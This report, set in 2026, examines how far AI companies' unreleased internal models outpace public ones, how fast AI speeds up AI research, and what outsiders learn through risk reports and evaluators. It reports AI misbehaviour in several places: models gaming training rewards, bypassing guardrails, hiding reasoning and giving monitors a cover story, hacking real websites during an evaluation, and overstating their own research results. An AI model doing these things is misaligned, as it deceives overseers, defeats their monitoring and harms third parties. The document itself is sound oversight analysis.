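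Two of Anthropic's internal tests come closer to research. Tom's Hardware reported that on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months before. In the other test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, reached about 52 times the original speed. This is a narrow skill, but it can speed up work on the next model because faster training code allows more experiments on the same computers.

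In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, so the figure depends partly on how well those models judge Claude's work. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the company's data, in which Claude leads internal research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. That extrapolation projects sixteen months ahead from only six months of data.

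OpenAI's figures on its researchers' spending on AI are evidence of heavy use, but they do not establish how much faster the research goes.

Staff estimates run much higher than METR's figure. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to say that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In March, the median answer in a company survey had been four times. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that the March figure, taken literally, means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up its AI in exchange for employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

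Self-reports have been wrong even about the direction of the effect. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The slowdown is out of date because models are now much stronger and developers have more practice with them, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

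METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that problem with a controlled comparison. Its pilot randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (code that adapts a trained model to a task) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 was the newest public Opus model when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, the restricted sibling of Fable. The comparison therefore gives a rough idea of how much the staff gained over anyone limited to Anthropic's public models, at least on one task with an easily measured result.

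### From more code to more research

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with the analysis, worked out what eight times as much code should mean for research. The simplest version treats a researcher's output as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β. For M = 8, that is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

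The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between coding and other work. Kwa tests other degrees, measured by a number called σ. When σ is low, the two go together like left and right shoes, and more code is of little use without more thinking. When it is high, one can stand in for the other, like butter and margarine. The answer barely moves:

| σ | Coding speed-up needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Rise in a researcher's output |
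|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If coding and thinking are hard to substitute for each other, researchers spend the time they save on thinking, so only an enormous coding speed-up could have produced eight times the code. If they are easy to substitute, researchers spend almost all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel because 8 is close to the square of e, the base of natural logarithms. Kwa calls this a fun mathematical coincidence.

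Several things could lower the result. AI may help less with the most important code, which brings the estimate down to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. Kwa takes a figure of 1.83 times as many lines from METR's earlier experiment, but calls the figure "sketchy". If it is right, the true rise in code is about 4.4 times and the rise in research output is about 2 times. Researchers may also be making things they would never have bothered to write by hand, or coding more because it has become fun. However, AI probably helps with more than code, which would raise the result. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

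Research also needs compute, so Kwa uses Greenblatt's suggestion that the overall speed of AI R&D rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. If eight times the code raises output per researcher by a factor of 2.83, the overall pace rises by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77.

Kwa did not find this reassuring. By the same formula, an overall doubling requires researchers to become about 3.5 times as productive, which would require automating more than 90% of coding. A company that waits for a doubling would therefore act very late. Compute is also tripling every year, which multiplies the total input to research by about 1.6 a year, regardless of how much AI helps researchers.

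Lines of code are quickly losing their value as a measure of useful work, as Anthropic's newer figure shows. According to Infobae, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. Kwa's coincidence does not hold at 45 times, where the same equations give a rise in researcher output by a factor of about 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1 and 12 if it is 2. If the two company figures count roughly the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a quarter, and it is hard to believe that useful work rose as much.

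Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from METR's doubling to the speed-up in researchers' labour. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms, and the growth of training compute had not sped up, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are about equally important, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on about ten times. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, and notes that it is close to the 12 from the Slack polls.

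Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 are hard to reconcile. Some of the difference may be real change, since Kwa used code figures from the spring and Cotra was writing in November. Some comes from the formulas, because Kwa's needs only 3.5 times the labour for a doubling. If Cotra's formula is right but researchers were still only 2.5 times as productive in October, AI would explain an overall speed-up of just 1.3 to 1.4 times. The rest would need another explanation, such as the late arrival of reasoning training, which nostalgebraist cites.

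### What models can do on their own

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". In its April account of Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic similarly described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment."

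In October 2026, Epoch AI tested how well models can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the evaluation, which asks a model to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the model had never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a problem for any company that relies on models to report on their own research. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

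In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar split. They gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions and one training method make a small sample, but all three cases agree with what Anthropic reported about engineering and judgment.

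High benchmark scores do not guarantee good work on messier tasks either. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two that top Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. This also makes AECI scores weaker evidence of research ability. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them.

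An internal model can help its successor arrive much sooner even if people still choose the research questions and judge the answers, and the model does only the engineering in between. This was the division of labor when METR made its estimate. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

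The failures in Epoch AI's test came from public models, Sol and Fable 5. Unreleased models have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. For now, only the companies can test whether those models could also have invented the training method.

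## Why companies hold models back and whether the gap will grow

A model can be good enough for a company's own engineers long before it is ready for the public, because staff can put up with one that is slow, expensive and only partly tested. Some delay before a release is therefore ordinary. Other reasons for holding a model back, such as keeping a good research tool away from competitors, grow stronger as models improve and could turn a gap of two or three months into a much longer one.

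### Safety testing and fear of misuse

Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, warn about the secrecy around internal models but welcome the months of testing and refinement before a major model's release. Safety concerns can stop a release late, as when OpenAI shelved a model just before its developer conference.

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it feared misuse. In March 2026 an error in Anthropic's content management system exposed a draft announcement of the model. According to a blog post, *the 120b ai funding milestone* (2026), Anthropic described Mythos in the draft as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company feared a wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

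Anthropic offered the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing so that defenders could use it before attackers had a comparable tool. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, and a flaw is dangerous from the moment an attacker can find it until people install the fix. If defenders get the model months earlier, they can find many of the flaws first.

Fixing the flaws takes longer. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports on VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of them. The ledger may lag behind the actual repairs, but the head start has produced far more discoveries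 than fixes.

### Government restrictions

In June 2026 the US government temporarily delayed two releases. It restricted Claude Fable 5 with export controls, which limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

The request to OpenAI concerned only its customers. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that the controls on Fable may also have delayed its use inside Anthropic, perhaps because US export rules can apply to foreign employees, but did not delay the development of new models. A government worried about a model can therefore unintentionally widen the internal-public gap, because the company's engineers can use the model while the public waits.

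### Costs, product work and rivals

Running a model for millions of people takes many chips, which a company has to order before it knows what demand will be. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. That spring Anthropic also made subscribers' five-hour session limits run out faster at busy times on weekdays, according to *ai 162 visions of mythos*. A chip shortage like this is a good reason not to offer the largest model to everyone, although the evidence does not link the shortage to any particular withheld model.

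When chips are short, Anthropic gives research priority. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* quotes the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, describing a level of computing power for model development "that we will not go below", even if customers become harder to serve.

A release also takes work that a model used only for internal research does not need. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) lists some of this work: building user interfaces and filters for dangerous requests, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, and dealing with lawyers and publicity. The company also has to train the model in skills that customers want but that contribute nothing to AI research, such as designing slides.

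Some models never seem worth the effort of releasing. Delaney and Acharya mention "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and keeps for its engineers. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers two more internal models. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, one is similar to Mythos and will probably not be widely used even inside the company. The other is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic intends it for internal use only. Neither was as large an advance as Mythos, and a modest improvement may not justify another launch.

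Rivals can copy some of a public model's abilities by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026) that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Rivals can also use a public model for their own research, and Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would "give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research". Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's assessment. But a company can sometimes sell a model and still keep rivals from using it for research. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research.

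### The case for holding back

Some people see the gap as useful. Delaney and Acharya call the time between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its public release an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to prepare, for example by letting security firms patch software before attackers get the same model. Delay also slows the race between developers, since a public release gives all of them a better research tool. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues mostly for early release, but calls this speed-up plausibly the biggest disadvantage of releasing.

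The post describes how a company might pursue the policy deliberately. It would never offer the public more than was already available elsewhere, and would keep its best models for defenders so that they always had better tools than attackers. This makes more sense for hacking than for biology, because a model can refuse to help with dangerous biology without hindering defenders much, while refusing to look for software flaws hurts the people trying to fix them.

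The policy has some serious weaknesses. Companies lose sales and have to stay disciplined for as long as it lasts. If a much stronger model reached the public anyway, which could happen through theft, people would have had little practice with anything like it. Delaney and Acharya point out that an adversary who steals a newly trained model catches up with the frontier at once, whereas one who waits for the release stays months behind.

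The case for holding a model back is strongest when the delay is short and specific people have specific work to do during it, as in Project Glasswing. It is much weaker for an indefinite delay, because hardly anyone outside the company can prepare for a model they know nothing about.

### Keeping future models internal for good

The debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over keeping future models internal grew out of safety fears. In Mills's Axios report of November 24, 2026, more than two dozen sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Rapid progress in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made the models difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

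According to the sources, more capable models get better at gaming the rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. The most advanced models also reveal less of their reasoning, and some have given human monitors a cover story. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was for companies to keep their best models internal and let outsiders benefit through products in areas such as science, mathematics and business. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

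OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

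"Many employees" gives no number, and worried employees have the most reason to talk to a reporter. But the sources come from two competing companies, and neither company disputed in its reply that the unreleased models are hard to control. Mills also attributes serious incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If that is right, unreleased models can harm people outside the companies that built them.

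### Patel's argument that the gap will widen

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that the gap will grow by default because releasing a model will have more downsides for the leading company and matter less to it. As progress speeds up, even a fixed delay before release means a larger gap in capability, and he expects the delay to get longer.

Launches distract companies from research, and this drawback is growing. If a launch sets research back by two weeks, a company moving at Anthropic's recent pace loses about one AECI point of progress, or two if the pace doubles. Releases also carry a political risk. Patel thinks AI may be able to automate some white-collar jobs from start to finish within a year or two. Each release could then threaten another group of workers and provoke the public or the government, while private research would attract less attention.

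Meanwhile the company would gain less from selling its current models. If it expects to reach superintelligence, getting there first would earn it far more than a few more months of ordinary sales. Patel concludes that AI companies are recursive self-improvement companies "that happen to be serving users on the way".

Anthropic's own plans lend this some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document the company filed before selling shares to the public as a business plan centered on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. By his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

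The argument about launch costs is less certain. Much of the work in a launch is engineering, which AI also speeds up, so a launch may take less staff time even as that time becomes more valuable. Secrecy also causes political problems, since the unreleased models made news in November anyway.

### Checking the figures on internal use

Patel supports his view of the companies' priorities with two figures, quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

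Both figures come from a letter Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to investors in Situational Awareness, the hedge fund he founded. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund is betting on Anthropic and that a stock analyst posted the letter online. The Next Web, which published the article, had not independently reviewed the letter. The figures are Aschenbrenner's rather than Anthropic's, and his fund gains if others think highly of the company.

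The 70% figure fits Anthropic's accounts. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of that spending went to serving customers. But a large research share does not show that a company is losing interest in customers, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power in any case.

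The growth in internal use is better evidence for Patel, but it is harder to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the company's estimate that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research computing power in one week of July. If research took about 70% of the total that week and customers took 30%, the calculation is:

AI-driven research = 0.12 × 70% ≈ 8% of all computing power

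share of Claude's use = 8 / (8 + 30) ≈ 21%

The estimate of a fifth in July lies between Aschenbrenner's figures of less than a tenth earlier in the year and a third later on, so a third is plausible but unconfirmed. The estimate is rough because it applies the split from the first half of the year to one week in July, assumes that "AI-driven research" means only running Claude, and leaves out employees who use Claude for other work.

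### Revenue, shareholders and competition

Anthropic still needs its customers' money to pay for research. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that computing costs took 58% of revenue, or about $9.7 billion, which agrees with the "nearly $10 billion" that Epoch AI's Josh You estimates. If customers again accounted for less than a third of the computing, serving them cost at most about $3.2 billion and brought in more than five times as much.

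Savings could not replace them for long. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its current spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year. If that spending keeps quadrupling annually, it alone would use up the cash in about fifteen months. Selling shares would extend that time, and salaries and other costs would shorten it. Unless investors agree to pay for everything, Anthropic is not close to being able to stop serving users, though Patel may be right that serving them will eventually become unnecessary.

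However, revenue depends on having a better product than competitors, and that product need not be the company's best model. Rao says that even ordinary consumers switch as soon as a new Opus model appears, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* judged the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic too close to call in mid-2026. Anthropic then had a weak third quarter by its own standards, with revenue up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz blames unpopular Opus models, concerns about how Fable retains data, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, as one would expect from a company under competitive pressure. But this pressure applies to public models, so if both companies keep their best models internal, neither loses customers to the other, and the gap can widen at both.

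Open-weight models limit how much companies can hold back. They trail the best closed models on sale by about four months, so if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped improving their public models, customers would soon have equally good alternatives. This limit may weaken if the companies withhold more. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) cites a US official who said that Washington sees distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that the official is right, open-weight developers would progress more slowly without strong public models to copy.

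Public shareholders are unlikely to force Anthropic to release a model. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic chooses most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to balance its shareholders' profits against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly.

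Shareholders might not want a release. An investor who shares Aschenbrenner's expectation of superintelligence in 2028 could prefer that Anthropic use its chips for research. More cautious investors have also had a warning from the company that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz notes, though, that Anthropic does not plan to slow frontier development alone, because it wants the whole industry to slow down together.

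### What would show which pressure is winning

The companies have begun to publish some of the evidence needed to settle this. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own charts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these charts include unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

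If the public can use something as capable as that model by February 2027, the lag is still about what it was in 2026. If it still can't by that summer, Patel's prediction will look much more plausible. The comparison should use capability scores as well as loss, because loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which account for much of what a finished model can do.

It would also help to know how companies divide their computing power, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they publish. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Customers' share of total computing power can mislead because one large training run temporarily lowers it, so the split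 of Claude's use between staff and customers is more informative. If the staff's share keeps rising while paying customers run into usage limits, the company is putting research ahead of customers.

Company behaviour after a rival's launch would be clearer evidence. If a company's public models fall behind and it still does not release a better internal one, it has decided that sales matter less than something else. It might also find a way to keep the sales without a release. Under the proposal Mills describes, companies would keep their best models internal and sell products built with them. If customers will pay for finished software or scientific results, revenue can keep growing, and companies lose their main commercial reason to close the gap.

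## What outsiders can learn about unreleased models

Anyone with enough time and money can test a public model without asking its developer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did this for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, looking for evidence that public models could speed up AI research. Researchers, journalists and customers cannot try an unreleased model, and without legal powers they cannot make the company tell them about it.

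Premise 1 of the case for iterative deployment is that people learn things from a model's real-world use that they cannot learn from tests. If so, society misses out on that knowledge whenever a company keeps a model internal, and it matters how much outsiders can learn in other ways.

### What people learn from public use

Rare failures usually turn up only when a model runs a great many times. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz cites one of Anthropic's own evaluations, in which the AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. In three of those cases it hacked real websites, a rate of about one in 47,000. If every run carries the same risk p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is:

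chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An evaluator would have about a 2% chance of seeing one of these hacks in 1,000 runs and about a 19% chance in 10,000. A million runs would produce about 21 hacks. These figures are rough because hacks are more likely on some tasks than others, but at such low rates a model can pass a careful test and still misbehave once millions of people use it.

The public also uses a model in ways its developer never thought to test. Users include teachers, fraudsters and people writing in languages that few of the company's engineers speak. Anyone can check the company's statements about a public model, for example by rerunning a benchmark after the company publishes a score. Epoch AI found, without inside data, that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had overstated their own research results.

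Internal use can match public use only in volume. If Aschenbrenner's unconfirmed estimate is right, Anthropic's staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, so rare failures have many chances to occur in internal use. But the work is less varied, nearly everyone who could notice a failure works for the company, and nobody outside can repeat a test.

Outsiders therefore depend on what reaches them through other channels:

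| Channel | What outsiders learn | Who controls it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | One model's test results and behaviour | The company | Usually at release |
| Risk reports | The company's view of its risks, including some from unreleased models | The company | Months apart, and already weeks old |
| Invited evaluators | Results of short tests | The company grants access and can often edit or redact | Usually at release |
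| Evaluators inside the company | Conclusions from internal data and interviews | The evaluator judges, and the company decides which evidence to release | Weeks or months after the events |
| Published feats | A model's best work in one field | The company | When the company chooses |
| Incidents | Failures that affect someone outside | Often the victim first, then the company | Days to months afterwards |
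| Employees | Opinions and unannounced facts | The employee | Unpredictably |

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a company's published account of one model's tests and behaviour. It usually comes out with the model, so a model that stays internal may never get one. Risk reports, in which a company assesses the dangers of its models as a group, partly make up for this.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, has sections on unreleased models and on the review before internal deployment, and a detailed appendix on how the company monitors internal use. Outsiders learned from the report that Anthropic has a model called Model 2, which it keeps for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Model 2 and Mythos 5 are "heavily" used inside the company for coding, agentic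 work and generating data.

Outsiders could not have inferred from public models how useful Model 2 was for building the next model. Mowshowitz notes that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On AECI, a measure of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. That score probably understated its usefulness for building the next model.

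Companies sometimes admit mistakes in these reports too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months of work with contractors, which included 133 million exchanges. Ordinary Claude users could not have noticed this themselves.

Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had volunteered a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. He added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it," which readers cannot check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's board, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

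The report also covered events only up to July 15, a month before it appeared. Anthropic was less sure of its conclusions about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports. It explained that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities."

### The factor of 2

One statement in the August report can be checked against the private version, which METR read while assessing Anthropic. The statement is about an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, meant to show when AI has greatly accelerated the company's research. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress."

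In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The press repeated this the same day, for example in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

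The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was defensible, since the estimate was 1.97 and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower. However, readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. The difference matters because the company might be a long way from the threshold at 1.2 but may already have crossed it at 1.97, given the wide margin of error. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

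In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 15 models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. This disagreement is mild, because METR was not certain that the threshold had been crossed, and models can cross an early warning threshold while the danger is still small.

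The delay is harder to excuse, because an early warning is of little use to outsiders if it reaches them sixteen weeks late. METR's review came out on November 5, twelve weeks after the public report and sixteen weeks after the date the report covered. By then most of Anthropic's staff had been able to use Model 4 for over a month. After reading METR's assessment in November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. In twelve weeks, outsiders went from hearing that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold to hearing that it apparently had, though Anthropic had held some of the evidence for the change all along. Brinsa calls the time between an internal advance and its disclosure "the window in which oversight either happens or doesn't."

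### What public release added in February

METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development, but it did not think the report had established this.

The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, a possibility that was the main issue by August.

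METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the published evidence. It agreed because of what people had learned since Anthropic released Opus 4.6, namely the results of METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. A lack of reports is informative only when many people have access to the model and would talk about it if it did something remarkable.

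This is good evidence for premise 1, because public use provided information that the company's own case lacked. Nothing similar was available for Model 2 in August. METR had far more internal data than in February, but it had no public record to compare with Anthropic's account and did not try the unreleased models itself.

Outside criticism influenced Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic planned changes to the public version, so METR wrote a second review to cover them. In that review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. That conclusion also did not cover Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic's staff began using in February.

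### Invited evaluators

Companies often let outside organisations test a model briefly before releasing it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the access times that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. Claude did much of the compiling and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The list also leaves out tests of undisclosed length. The last two rows below come from METR's own summaries.

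| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days |
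| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of this kind. Every period in the table is shorter. Apollo Research had access to Opus 4.6 before its release but declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

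More time alone would not remove every limit on outside testing. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, but could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without harder tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (2026) relied mostly on evidence from Anthropic, with METR's own tests as a supplement. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

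The evaluators also depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some testers told Axios that they now get days of access instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single, rate-limited connection to the model with other testers. METR says on its website that AI companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

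A more basic problem is that these tests take place because a release is coming, so a model with no planned release has no deadline for testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that evaluators should test models during training instead, because "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

METR has done this once on a larger scale. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. METR examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm intentionally inside a company. It gave each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish. The exercise is especially useful for learning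 about Google's and Meta's internal models, because outsiders know so little about them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A few evaluators have worked on site at AI companies. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that the company uses to monitor its AI agents. Embedded evaluators can see how a company uses a model, which they could not learn by testing it through an outside connection. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed also relied on this kind of access.

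How much outsiders can learn from an external review depends on its terms. For METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 (2026), METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under stricter terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They had to rely on Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

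The right to disclose redactions matters because readers who know what kind of evidence is missing can treat the conclusions more cautiously. If a company can silently veto a whole review, readers can't tell whether nobody examined the model or the company suppressed the review. METR's November terms were clearly better, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

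Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators in the autumn, and Brinsa cites a Reuters report from October 15 that METR would get employee-level access to the company's models. If METR uses that access to test unreleased models, it would fix one of the main weaknesses of its November assessment. But one group with employee-level access still cannot replace public scrutiny, because it has a small staff and nobody outside can repeat its tests.

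### Proofs and other published results

A company can also publish something that an unreleased model has made. Outsiders can check a mathematical proof line by line without trusting the company or having access to the model, so a proof is the most reliable evidence they get. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would be strong evidence that the company had a model with extraordinary mathematical ability, though outsiders would still have to rely on the company's account of how much of the proof the model produced.

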